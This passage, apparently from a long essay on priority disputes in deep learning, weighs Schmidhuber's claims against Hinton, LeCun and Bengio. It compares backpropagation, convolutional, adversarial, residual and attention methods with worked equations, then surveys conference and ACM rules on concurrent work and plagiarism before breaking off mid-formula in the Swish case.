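About a tenth of Bengio's citations come from one paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images or text and another tries to spot them. Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025) gives 105,000 citations for this paper, compared with 11,000 for Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity. The difference is mainly because so many people now write AI papers, and because physicists can use Einstein's theory without citing him. Bengio was already well known when he and his co-authors published the paper in 2014,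 so his citation count partly results from his reputation.

### Schmidhuber's objection

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked on deep networks since the early 1990s, first in Munich and later in Switzerland, objected to the *Nature* review within weeks. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* (2015), he used LeCun's joke as an accusation. He wrote that the three "heavily cite each other" but failed to credit the field's pioneers, and he listed nine points that he said the review had left out or misrepresented.

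The review's reference list largely supports two of Schmidhuber's complaints about self-citation. He wrote that the review cites only the three researchers' own laboratories for the revival around 2006, and all four references there are to papers by one of the three and his co-authors. He also wrote that they "almost exclusively" cite their own papers from after 2005 on the role of unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. Six of the eight references fit that description. But he chose these passages because they supported his case, so they don't show how often the three cite themselves overall, or whether they do so more than he does in his own survey of deep learning.

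His charge that the review fails to credit the pioneers is too broad. Its reference list includes Rosenblatt, Werbos and Kunihiko Fukushima, who built a forerunner of convolutional networks. It also includes a paper by Schmidhuber's group on recognising traffic signs and the 1997 paper in which he and Sepp Hochreiter introduced LSTM, a network for sequences such as speech. A note beside the LSTM paper calls it "a crucial ingredient in recent advances".

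Some omissions are still hard to defend. The review doesn't mention Alexey Ivakhnenko, who according to Schmidhuber published a working method for training deep networks in 1965, or Seppo Linnainmaa, who published the modern form of backpropagation in 1970. The review had much less space than Schmidhuber's 33-page survey, but it cites 103 references and had room for two more.

Schmidhuber also has an interest in the outcome. The first three of his nine points are mainly about other people's work, but each of the other six includes something by his own group. His points may still be right, but both histories give a large part to the people who wrote them.

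### Having an idea and making it work

LeCun responded to such complaints in late 2022, after Schmidhuber had accused him of presenting old ideas as new in a different paper. He told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber seems to think someone with "the germ of an idea" should get all the credit for what comes after. LeCun instead described "a whole chain of contributions", in which one person has the idea and tries it on toy problems, others make it work on real ones, and others turn it into products. He said that getting the idea to work is often the hard part.

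Schmidhuber replied, again in Analytics India Magazine, that in science the dates on publications and patents settle such disputes. He pointed out that GPS relies on Einstein's ideas, though Einstein did not build it.

LeCun's description of Schmidhuber's view doesn't match Schmidhuber's 2015 critique, which says that whoever popularises a method "should get credit for popularizing it", though not for inventing it. Both men accept that later contributors deserve some credit. They disagree about how much credit the original idea deserves, which publication dates can't settle.

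LeCun's argument also doesn't excuse leaving an inventor out of a history. A review can name the person who thought of a method even if 90% of the credit belongs to the people who made it work. And some of the work that Schmidhuber defends had gone well beyond toy problems. In 2011 his group's convolutional networks won a competition to recognise traffic signs, with an error rate half that of humans and a third that of the nearest rival program. Schmidhuber describes AlexNet as very similar to that system.

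The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes the harsher accusation, in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, that LeCun has repeatedly used other people's ideas without credit, including for convolutional networks. This is one critic's opinion, and judging it would require comparing the methods.

### Why these three?

The ImageNet result probably did most to make the three famous, because it convinced people who had no reason to like them. But good results alone can't explain why Schmidhuber's group, which had won contests with similar networks a year earlier, became less famous. The choice of contest may have mattered. Many leading vision researchers had spent years on ImageNet, which had 1,000 kinds of object, and they could more easily dismiss a program that reads traffic signs as a special case.

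Admirers tend to attribute the group's reputation to persistence. In his book of interviews, Martin Ford introduces LeCun as one of a small group whose "effort and persistence led directly" to the deep learning revolution. Continuing to work on neural networks until 2012 did take persistence, but Schmidhuber had also persisted, as had researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen and Stephen Grossberg, who kept research on the subject going in the 1970s. Hinton gives much of the credit to better hardware and more data, with only "a slight improvement in the techniques". Schmidhuber agrees that everybody had to wait for faster computers.

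CIFAR's support helps explain why the three became known as a group. It paid for them to meet and gave them a shared programme eight years before ImageNet, so they were already a recognisable team to credit when neural networks took off. Hinton thinks the programme was key to their progress, but nobody can know how they would have done without it, and Schmidhuber's group also had public funding, from Switzerland, Germany and elsewhere.

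Former students may have spread the founders' reputation. People tend to cite and recommend their old supervisors, and a student who comes to run a large laboratory can hire others with the same training. Hinton's former student Sutskever, for example, co-founded OpenAI. But Schmidhuber's students did well too, including Alex Graves, who later worked with Hinton and then at Google DeepMind. There seems to be no systematic comparison of where each group's students went, so it is hard to say how much this mattered.

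Mutual citation can't explain why Hinton, LeCun and Bengio have so many citations. Even if Hinton and LeCun had written 1,500 papers between them, and each paper had cited five of Bengio's, that would be only 0.75% of his million citations.

A few citations in a review that newcomers read could have had a larger effect, however. Newcomers who learned the history of deep learning from the *Nature* review would have learned to cite the papers it cites. One could test this by comparing papers that cite the review with papers on the same topics that don't. If those that cite it are much more likely to credit the 2006 papers and leave out Ivakhnenko, the review probably influenced whom their authors credited.

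For journalists, a story about three friends whom everybody had doubted and who were right all along was easier to write than one about dozens of people who each contributed a piece. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) begins with LeCun's first revolution in AI, in 1995, which turned out to be "a false dawn", and presents his work at Facebook as a second chance. Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record* still introduced Bengio alongside Hinton and LeCun.

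Press coverage probably helps to explain why the public knows three names instead of ten, but it can't have caused the technical success, since most of the coverage came later. The Turing Award made the list of three look official. It left Ng, Krizhevsky and Schmidhuber in what Merton would have called the 41st chair, the position of people who merit an honor but don't receive it.

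## Who had the main ideas of deep learning first?

Schmidhuber's main complaint about the founders of deep learning is that they present other people's methods without naming the inventors. A good way to check such a claim is to write the older and newer methods in the same notation and see how they differ. For backpropagation they barely differ, because the rule for calculating derivatives was complete by 1970. The famous networks of the 2010s share only part of their mathematics with the 1990 and 1991 work that Schmidhuber compares them with.

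### Backpropagation

Training a network requires knowing how much its error would change if a given weight (the adjustable strength of a connection) rose slightly. This number, the derivative of the error with respect to that weight, is awkward to calculate for a weight near the input, because the weight affects the error through many later units.

Werbos, in *Backpropagation Through Time*, gives a small example with two steps:

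*z*₂ = 4*z*₁

*z*₃ = 3*z*₁ + 5*z*₂

If *z*₁ rises by 1, *z*₃ rises by 3 directly. But *z*₂ also rises by 4, which adds another 5 × 4 = 20, so the total effect is 23. Backpropagation finds this number by starting from the result. Let *g* be the total effect of each number on *z*₃. Then

*g*₃ = 1

*g*₂ = 5*g*₃ = 5

*g*₁ = 3*g*₃ + 4*g*₂ = 3 + 20 = 23.

In a network with a million weights, a single backward pass gives all million derivatives and takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. Finding them by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million extra runs.

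Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, and his thesis did not mention neural networks. The mathematician Andreas Griewank, who rediscovered the method himself in 1987, explains Linnainmaa's version in Griewank (2012), *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*. Suppose a calculation produces a series of numbers *u*, each from some of the earlier ones. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the direct effect of *u*ⱼ on *u*ᵢ, and *g*ⱼ the total effect of *u*ⱼ on the final result. Then

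*g*ⱼ = Σ *g*ᵢ*d*ᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over every *u*ᵢ that uses *u*ⱼ directly. This is the rule that gave 23 in the example.

The paper that made the method famous is by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. In their networks, unit *j* multiplies the outputs *y*ᵢ of earlier units by weights *w*ⱼᵢ and adds them up to get *x*ⱼ. A smooth S-shaped function then turns *x*ⱼ into the unit's own output *y*ⱼ, between 0 and 1. The final result is the error, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. If *g* now stands for the effect on the error, their backward pass is

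*g*(*x*ⱼ) = *g*(*y*ⱼ) × *y*ⱼ(1 − *y*ⱼ)

*g*(*w*ⱼᵢ) = *g*(*x*ⱼ) × *y*ᵢ

*g*(*y*ᵢ) = Σ *g*(*x*ⱼ) × *w*ⱼᵢ.

Each line is Linnainmaa's rule with a particular direct effect filled in. For example, the direct effect of a weight on *x*ⱼ is the output *y*ᵢ that the weight multiplies. The two methods calculate derivatives in the same way.

Linnainmaa used the derivatives to estimate errors in a calculation, whereas Rumelhart and colleagues used them to improve a network by changing its weights. At each step they moved every weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's error, and added a fraction of the previous step to speed up learning. They started from small random weights because units that begin with identical weights can stay identical.

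The 1986 paper then showed what such a network can learn. One network learned to decide whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical, using only two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Another learned facts about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, such as who Colin's aunts are. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. Four test cases are very few, but the hidden units were more interesting. One had come to represent a person's generation and another the branch of the family, although the input included neither.

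#### Before and after Linnainmaa

Linnainmaa was not clearly first either. In a 2014 mailing-list post, *Who invented backpropagation?*, Schmidhuber traces the idea to engineers such as Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson, who in 1960 and 1961 used the chain rule to work backwards through control systems. Stuart Dreyfus simplified their derivation in 1962. Schmidhuber gives Linnainmaa priority for the efficient modern form because the earlier methods went from one whole layer to the next and did not explicitly handle missing connections or links that skip layers. He adds that the engineers may have found these refinements obvious.

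Griewank says that a chemical engineer named Ostrowski found and used the method about five years before Linnainmaa. But Ostrowski published it in 1971, so who was first depends on whether one counts discovery or publication.

Paul Werbos has a better claim than any of them to the idea of training a neural network this way. By his own account, he presented it to the Harvard faculty in 1972. They doubted that such complicated calculations were valid, so he proved a general chain rule. In interviews collected in Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, Werbos says that Marvin Minsky declined to support him because biologists considered a neuron to be either on or off, while the method needs outputs that vary smoothly. Werbos also says that when he wrote up a simpler version, his thesis committee told him it was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

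Werbos finally used the method in his 1974 thesis to fit a model that forecast nationalism and political change. The model was not a neural network, and Schmidhuber dates the first application to neural networks to a 1981 paper by Werbos. Schmidhuber also writes that the 1974 thesis lacked the efficient form of the method. This claim is hard to reconcile with Werbos's account, in which his chain rule gives all the derivatives in one pass, though Werbos wrote that account 16 years after the thesis.

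Few people noticed Werbos's thesis, *Beyond Regression*. He lent a copy to the pattern recognition researcher Laveen Kanal in 1975, and it soon disappeared under other papers on Kanal's desk. Kanal later wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned neural networks.

Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in 1982. According to interviews quoted by Liu, Hinton at first told him it wouldn't work, partly because he expected it to get stuck in poor solutions. Hinton preferred his own method, the Boltzmann machine, and returned to backpropagation only after trying for more than a year to make the Boltzmann machine work well. None of his students wanted to program backpropagation, so he did it himself in a weekend.

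### What Hinton said in 2020

The 1986 paper has only four references, one of them to a chapter by the same three people. It credits David Parker and LeCun with finding variants independently but cites neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos.

The omission became news after Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, a Japanese award for technology. Honda's announcement credited him with creating backpropagation, and Schmidhuber published a long objection. Hinton replied on Reddit in 2020, as reported in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*. He wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields. He said he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because "when we first published we did not know the history". He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting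 internal representations, which in his view made it popular.

According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoff Hinton Agrees That He Didn’t Invent Backpropagation*, Hinton also accused Schmidhuber of using several names on Wikipedia to make it look as if other people agreed with him. Schmidhuber answered that these were personal attacks and did not challenge any of the facts in his post. He was right about the history of backpropagation, since Hinton had conceded the main point.

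Hinton's explanation for 1986 is believable. Linnainmaa's thesis was in Finnish, and when he published some of it in English in 1976, he presented it as work on rounding errors. Griewank says the work got little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. Rumelhart gave an interviewer much the same explanation, adding that perhaps they should have searched harder for earlier work.

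But not knowing the history in 1986 doesn't excuse leaving it out later. Schmidhuber's rule is that people who reinvent something must say so once they find out, and Hinton did that on Reddit. The 2015 *Nature* review followed the rule only in part, citing Werbos but omitting Linnainmaa. Griewank's article had come out three years earlier, and Schmidhuber had posted his own history in 2014.

### Convolutional networks

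A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. In one dimension, the output at position *n* is

*y*(*n*) = *f*(Σ *w*(*v*)*x*(*n* + *v*) + *b*),

where *x* is the input, *b* is a constant, *f* is a simple function such as the S-shaped one above, and *v* runs over the positions under the filter. The weights *w*(*v*) don't depend on *n*. Take the filter (−1, 1) and ignore *f* and *b*. On the input 0, 0, 1, 1 it gives 0, 1, 0, which marks the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves one place to the left, the input is 0, 1, 1, 1 and the output is 1, 0, 0. The filter finds the edge wherever it is.

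Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this into the neocognitron, which he published in Japanese in 1979 and in English the next year. In Fukushima (1980), *Neocognitron*, the output of a pattern-detecting cell is a constant times

φ((*e* − *h*)/(1 + *h*)), with *e* = Σ *w*(*v*)*x*(*n* + *v*).

Here *h* is an inhibiting signal from the same patch of the image, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. The weighted sum *e* is the same as in the modern formula, and all the cells in one "plane" use the same weights. A second kind of cell responds when at least one detector in a small area responds strongly, so a small shift in the image has little effect on its response. The neocognitron alternates layers of these two kinds of cell, as later convolutional networks do.

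LeCun's group at Bell Labs used a similar structure to read handwritten zip codes. (LeCun then wrote his surname as two words.) The network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) also alternates layers of shared filters with layers that average neighbouring outputs. It has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights and constants to learn, because the filters are shared.

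The two networks differ mainly in how they learn. Fukushima's program received no labels. For each picture, it found the detectors that responded most strongly, strengthened their connections to the active inputs, and copied the change to every other cell in the same plane. Its detectors therefore learned patterns that appeared often. Le Cun and colleagues trained their network on labeled digits using backpropagation. Each weight is shared across all positions, so its derivative is the sum of its effects at those positions. This training produces filters that help distinguish one digit from another, such as a 3 from an 8.

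The Bell Labs network misread 3.4% of its test digits. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error rate for those was about 4.6%. Rejecting the 9% of handwritten digits classified with the least confidence lowered that rate to 1%, but Le Cun and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the test digits, which makes the 1% figure look slightly too good.

LeCun's group acknowledged that their design was "reminiscent of the Neocognitron", Fukushima's network, and named backpropagation as the notable difference. They also credited weight sharing to earlier work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams.

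They do not cite two earlier projects that had already combined convolution with backpropagation. In an August 2025 post that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX republished, Schmidhuber says that Alex Waibel trained a network in 1987 whose filters move along a speech recording, and that Wei Zhang and colleagues trained a two-dimensional network in 1988 to recognise letters. Waibel and Zhang's group both presented their work at meetings in Japan. Marcus also cites Zhang's work to argue that LeCun was not the first to train a convolutional network by backpropagation.

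Marcus and Schmidhuber are right about the dates, but the dates don't show that LeCun took anything from Zhang. News of a talk at a Japanese applied physics conference may not have reached New Jersey within a year, and several people are likely to combine two published methods at around the same time. The charge that LeCun hid where the idea came from also doesn't fit, because he named Fukushima in the paper and stated how the method differed from his.

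LeCun generally answers such complaints by saying that making an idea work is often the hard part. Schmidhuber replies in the 2025 post that doing so largely depended on whether a laboratory could afford the latest computers, which he says were 100 times cheaper per calculation in 1989 than in 1979. He includes his own group in this, describing its prize-winning image networks of 2011 as mostly engineering and scaling up. Cheaper computers certainly helped, but even on a faster computer, Fukushima's learning rule could not have used the labels on the zip codes.

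### Adversarial training

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, including Bengio, published *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into an image, and a discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is real. If *x* is a real image, the discriminator's loss is

−log *D*(*x*) − log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))).

Training changes the discriminator *D* to make the loss smaller and the generator *G* to make it larger. If the discriminator gives a real image a 0.9 probability of being real and a fake one 0.1, the loss is 0.21. If the generator improves until its fakes get 0.5, the loss rises to 0.80. Goodfellow and colleagues sometimes gave the generator a slightly different goal because it learned faster that way, so the two networks' goals are exactly opposed in the theory but not in all of their training.

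Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, dates adversarial networks to February 1990, when he was working on artificial curiosity. In his system, a controller *C* chooses an action *a*, and a model *M* predicts what will happen next. If *o* is the actual outcome, the loss is

(*M*(*a*) − *o*)².

Training changes *M* to reduce this and *C* to increase it. Training therefore leads the controller to situations that the model can't yet predict, which should help the model learn.

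His work on predictability minimisation followed in 1991. A network represents its input by several numbers *y*ᵢ, and for each one a predictor *P*ᵢ guesses its value from the others. The loss is

Σ (*P*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

The predictors learn to reduce the prediction error, and the network that produces the numbers learns to increase it. If that works, each number carries information that the others don't.

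In all three methods, one network is trained to reduce a prediction error and another to increase it. Schmidhuber deserves credit for publishing this idea long before 2014. He also makes the stronger claim that generative adversarial networks are a special case of his curiosity system, in which the action is the generated image and the outcome is 1 if the image belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise.

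The formula can be stretched to cover this, but the older system lacks an essential element, the real images that the discriminator also trains on. Without them, the discriminator could label every image fake and always be right. They also give the generator something to imitate, and Goodfellow and colleagues proved that in the ideal case its images end up with the same distribution as the real ones. A curious controller has no examples to imitate, and it might even spend its time watching television static, which no model can predict. Schmidhuber dealt with that problem in 1991 by rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of their error.

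The 2014 paper does not discuss the curiosity work, but it does compare adversarial networks with predictability minimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues give three differences:

- The contest is the only thing that trains their networks, whereas in the earlier method it is an extra that keeps the numbers independent while the network does another task.
- Their generator passes a whole image to the other network, whereas each of the older predictors tries to match a single number.
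- Their method is a game between two networks, whereas the older one is an ordinary problem of minimising a loss.

In a 2020 reply, Schmidhuber rejected the last point, and the formula supports him, since one side minimises exactly what the other maximises. He also objected to the first point, because the contest can be used without another task. The second difference is real and matters a lot for generating images.

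In December 2016, Schmidhuber interrupted Goodfellow's tutorial at NIPS (now NeurIPS) to ask how adversarial networks compared with predictability minimisation. Goodfellow said that they had already discussed the matter by email and that he would rather use the time to teach the audience about his own subject. The exchange publicised both men's positions but added nothing to the technical argument.

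### Residual networks

Networks with dozens of layers used to be very hard to train. In a plain network, each layer replaces its input *x* with a function *H*(*x*). Backpropagation multiplies the effects of all the layers together, so if each layer halves the signal, 50 layers shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵ and the early layers learn almost nothing.

Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber offered a solution in *Highway Networks*, posted in May 2015. Each layer computes

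*y* = *T* × *H*(*x*) + (1 − *T*) × *x*.

The gate *T* is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from *x*. When *T* is 0, the layer passes its input on unchanged. In December 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft posted *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, which introduced ResNet. Its layers compute

*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*).

Schmidhuber writes that "a ResNet is a Highway Net whose gates are always open". To test this, give the two parts of a highway layer separate gates:

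*y* = *T* × *H*(*x*) + *C* × *x*.

With *T* = 1 and *C* = 1, this becomes *H*(*x*) + *x*, which is the ResNet formula with *H* in place of *F*. But the highway networks of May 2015 set *C* to 1 − *T*, so when *T* is 1, *C* is 0 and the direct path is closed. Schmidhuber's description is therefore true of the general two-gate formula, but not of the networks his group trained.

Suppose *x* is 2 and *H*(*x*) is 0.5. A highway layer takes a weighted average of the two, so its output can be anything from 0.5 to 2, depending on the gate. A residual layer adds them to get 2.5. A highway layer could also produce 2.5 if it learned a different *H*. With the gate at one half, *H*(*x*) would have to be 3. But *H* would then have to reproduce the input as well as the change to it, while in a residual layer *H* only has to compute the change.

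The gates also affect how much of the training signal reaches the earlier layers. If *T* stays at 0.1 and *H* contributes nothing to the signal, each highway layer passes back 90% of it, which leaves about 0.5% after 50 layers. A residual layer passes all of it back along the direct path. A highway network can match this by closing its gates completely, but it has to learn to do so or start with them nearly closed.

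Kaiming He and colleagues did cite highway networks. They described them as concurrent work and pointed out that the gates have weights to learn, while their own direct path has none. They also noted that highway networks had not shown better accuracy at extreme depth. Highway networks with 100 layers had been trained on handwritten digits, whereas a ResNet with 152 layers was part of the system that won the 2015 ImageNet competition. The highway networks work was posted seven months earlier, so "concurrent" is a loose description, though preprint dates don't show when He's group had its idea.

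In a 2016 follow-up, He and colleagues put coupled gates into a network with 110 layers that classified small photographs. The best gated version had an error rate of 8.7%, compared with 6.6% for the plain sum. This suggests that removing the gates was a substantive change, although the researchers had an interest in the result and gates might do better in other kinds of network.

The direct path is older than both designs. LSTM, the 1997 network by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, carries information from one moment to the next by adding to a stored value, an idea Schmidhuber traces to Hochreiter's 1991 thesis. The update, *c*(new) = *c*(old) + change, has the same form as a residual layer, but LSTM uses the same weights at every moment, while the layers of a ResNet have different ones.

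### Attention

Attention lets a network retrieve information from earlier in a text. Each earlier word has a key *k*, which works like a label, and a value *v*, which holds its content. The current word has a query *q*, and the closer an earlier word's key is to that query, the more of the earlier word's value the network retrieves. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built the Transformer around this operation in 2017.

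Schmidhuber says he had a version of it in 1991. According to akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, he dates the technical report to 26 March of that year. It describes what he calls a fast weight programmer, and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, explains the principle: the output of one network is the set of weights of another. In today's terms, the first network produces a key and a value at each step and adds their product to a table of weights *W*:

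*W* ← *W* + *vk*ᵀ

*y* = *Wq*.

The product *vk*ᵀ is a table in which each entry is one number from *v* multiplied by one number from *k*. The original design also allowed a squashing function on the stored weights, but the comparison works only without it.

Take two keys, *k*₁ = (1, 0) and *k*₂ = (0, 1), with values *v*₁ = (10, 0) and *v*₂ = (0, 10). After both steps, *W* has the rows (10, 0) and (0, 10). The query *q* = (2, 1) then gives

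*Wq* = (20, 10).

Linear attention keeps the keys and values separate and weights each value by how well its key matches the query, which it measures by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The matches here are 2 and 1, so the answer is

2*v*₁ + 1*v*₂ = (20, 10).

The two results agree for any vectors, because both are Σ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ · *q*) with the multiplications in a different order. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber pointed this out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). The equality holds for linear attention without normalisation, where the weights on the values need not add up to 1.

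The 2017 Transformer uses softmax attention, which raises *e* to the power of each match and then divides each result by the sum of the results. (It also scales the matches first, which this example omits.) The weights in the example become *e*²/(*e*² + *e*) = 0.73 and *e*/(*e*² + *e*) = 0.27, and the answer is (7.3, 2.7).

The difference matters more when keys overlap. If we add a third key, (0.6, 0.8), and look up the first value with the query (10, 0), the matches are 10, 0 and 6. Linear attention mixes in 0.6 parts of the third value for every part of the first, and a longer query wouldn't change that ratio. Softmax gives the first value 98% of the weight and the third less than 2%. Softmax can therefore pick out one item even when other keys are similar, while the 1991 rule can do so only when the keys are very different.

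The older rule also has an advantage, because its table stays the same size however long the text is, whereas softmax attention has to keep every key and value and compare each new query with all of them. This is why researchers became interested in linear attention again around 2020. Schlag and colleagues also tried to reduce the confusion between overlapping keys by changing the rule so that the network removes the old value stored under a key before storing the new one.

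The 1991 network is a mathematical ancestor of linear attention, but it lacks the softmax weights that distinguish the Transformer's attention. Those came from separate work by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio, who used them in 2014 to let a translation system look back at the words of the original sentence. Vaswani and colleagues cite the 2014 paper but not the fast weight work, and they seem not to have formally replied to Schmidhuber's claim.

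Part of the 1991 rule had also been published earlier. In 1972, Kohonen described a memory that stores pairs of vectors by adding up outer products like *vk*ᵀ. Schmidhuber added a network that learns by gradient descent which keys and values to store.

### Four ways to be first

People who argue about these cases often mean different things by "invented". They may mean the first publication of the idea, the first system that learned with it by gradient descent, the first demonstration that convinced other researchers, or the work that people went on to use. The table gives my best answer for each.

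| Method | First idea | First working system | First convincing demonstration | Most influence on current practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | Werbos's political forecasts, 1974 | Family-tree and symmetry networks, 1986 | The same 1986 networks |
| Convolutional networks | Neocognitron, 1979 | Waibel's speech network, 1987 | Zip-code network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
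| Adversarial training | Artificial curiosity, 1990 | Predictability minimisation, 1991 | Generative adversarial networks, 2014 | Generative adversarial networks, 2014 |
| Residual connections | Hochreiter's thesis, 1991 | LSTM, 1997; highway networks, 2015 | ResNet, 2015 | ResNet, 2015 |
| Attention | Fast weight programmers, 1991 | Fast weight programmers, 1991 | Translation with softmax attention, 2014 | Transformer, 2017 |

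The table has a different name in each column for convolutional networks. Several other entries are debatable. An engineer could put Kelley in the first column for backpropagation, and someone who thinks the real examples are the essential part of adversarial training could put Goodfellow in every column of the adversarial training row.

Influence is the hardest to judge, because similar equations don't show that anyone read the earlier paper. Liu separates "priority" from "paternity", by which he means having led to later work. He credits Linnainmaa with only priority, Rumelhart with only paternity, and Werbos with both. Werbos's paternity is doubtful, since Rumelhart said he had no idea that Werbos had worked on the method, and the 1986 paper spread it. Fukushima may have a stronger case for both, because LeCun's group knew the neocognitron and noted the resemblance. However, they describe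 their network as a direct extension of their own earlier ones.

Each side also tends to choose the criterion that suits it. Hinton bases his claim about backpropagation on demonstrating that it worked, and LeCun favours crediting people who make things work. Schmidhuber usually argues from who had the idea first, but on image recognition he also stresses a demonstration, that his group's network was the first to beat humans in a contest. In the preface to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), he admits that his familiarity with his own group's work surely biased his history. If he consistently credited whoever had the idea first, he would have to share the credit for attention with Kohonen, just as he asks Hinton to share the credit for backpropagation with Linnainmaa.

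## How are priority disputes settled, and why do many stay open?

Nobody in machine learning has the job of deciding who had an idea first. Reviewers judge whether a submission is new enough to publish, and programme chairs, who run a conference, decide whether to accept it or punish its authors. Professional societies investigate misconduct in their own publications. Prize committees choose winners, survey writers choose whom to name, and everyone else can argue in public. All of them can affect who gets the credit, but none can make the others accept its decision.

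### Two papers three months apart

Conferences don't expect authors to know about work that came out just before they submitted. They call such work contemporaneous or concurrent, and the three main conferences define it differently.

NeurIPS 2026 counts papers that "appeared online after March 1st, 2026" as contemporaneous. That cutoff is about two months before the 6 May deadline in its *Call For Papers 2026*. ICML does the same for work made public "less than two months before the full-paper submission deadline". ICLR also allows two months, but requires comparisons only with peer-reviewed papers, and "arXiv is not considered a peer-reviewed venue".

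Suppose Ana posts a preprint on arXiv exactly three months before a deadline, and Ben submits a paper with the same idea on the day of the deadline.

| Conference | Ana's preprint | Cut-off | Ben's deadline | Must Ben compare his work with Ana's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 February 2026 | 1 March 2026 | 6 May 2026 | Yes |
| ICML 2026 | 28 October 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | Yes |
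| ICLR 2026 | 24 June 2025 | 24 July 2025 | 24 September 2025 | No, because it is only on arXiv |

If Ana had posted her preprint one month before the deadline, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would not reject Ben's paper for lacking a comparison with hers. NeurIPS would still expect him to cite and discuss her work, while ICLR would encourage him to cite it if he knew about it. NeurIPS and ICML also require authors to cite work that influenced them, however recent, but often only Ben knows what influenced him.

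arXiv dates can be misleading about whether two papers are concurrent. Suppose Ana posts a preprint on 20 March 2026, and Ben submits to NeurIPS on 6 May but doesn't post his own preprint until 20 June. The preprints are three months apart, but NeurIPS treats them as contemporaneous because Ana posted less than two months before Ben submitted. A two-month window would not have made highway networks and ResNet concurrent, since they were posted seven months apart.

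These rules determine whether a conference may reject a paper. They don't settle who had the idea first, so NeurIPS can accept Ben's paper and leave readers to find out that Ana had the idea before him.

### Missing citations and plagiarism

Reviewers deal with most missing citations, and they have reason to be lenient. ICML tells them that citing all related work is "difficult and often unnecessary", and asks them to consider whether the missing papers would change the conclusions. This is a sensible way to judge a paper, but it does little to ensure that inventors are credited, because naming them hardly ever changes an experiment's result.

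Plagiarism is more serious. NeurIPS punishes it the same way as collusion, and can also inform the author's employer. Its chairs hear the accused, decide quickly because the conference is approaching, and allow no appeal.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a standing committee for such cases. ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023) defines plagiarism as taking another's work and including it "as one's own without proper attribution and citation of the original source". The definition covers text, images, research artifacts and "other intellectual property", so it might extend to ideas. But somebody who reinvents a method without having heard of the original hasn't taken anything. ACM's authorship policy similarly calls for attribution to everyone "whose work is included" in the new paper. Neither document makes it an offence in itself to overlook earlier work.

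Authors who used somebody's work can't excuse a missing citation by saying they forgot it. ACM can retract a paper even for a careless mistake. For intentional or repeated misconduct, it normally bars people from its publications for two years, or five in severe cases.

ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* describes a dispute over an idea that ended with a clear ruling. A graduate student reviewed a conference paper, then ran experiments using similar techniques and published them without referring to it. The student's co-authors didn't know where the ideas had come from. ACM retracted the student's paper and barred the student for two years. It could do this because the student had demonstrably read the earlier work, which nobody can show in most priority disputes.

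ACM has also punished people for manipulating citations. The organisers of several conferences inserted references to their own work into other people's papers, in some cases without the authors' knowledge, and some of their collaborators padded papers with irrelevant self-citations. The manipulation affected more than 100 papers. ACM banned one person for 25 years and another for 10. It doesn't name the conferences or their field.

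From 2017 to 2025, ACM received 376 complaints about all kinds of misconduct. It dismissed 95, found a violation in 115 and no violation in 68, and had yet to resolve 98. The resolved cases took 7.7 months on average, and that average will probably rise as the slower cases finish.

ACM can only investigate its own publications. Its *Submitting and Investigating Claims* directs other complaints to the publisher concerned, although ACM may refer a complaint about one of its members to a separate ethics committee. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are not ACM conferences, so ACM's plagiarism committee cannot investigate most of the papers in these disputes.

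### Swish

One of the clearest disputes, over an activation function, ended within days without needing a committee ruling. An activation function is the simple function that a unit in a neural network applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. In 2017 the most common one was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, used a program to look for something better. It combined simple parts, such as *x*², sin *x* and max(*x*, 0), into candidate functions, trained a small image network with each one, and used the resulting accuracy to guide the search. The researchers, who worked at Google Brain, chose

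*f*(*x*) = *x* · σ(β*x*),

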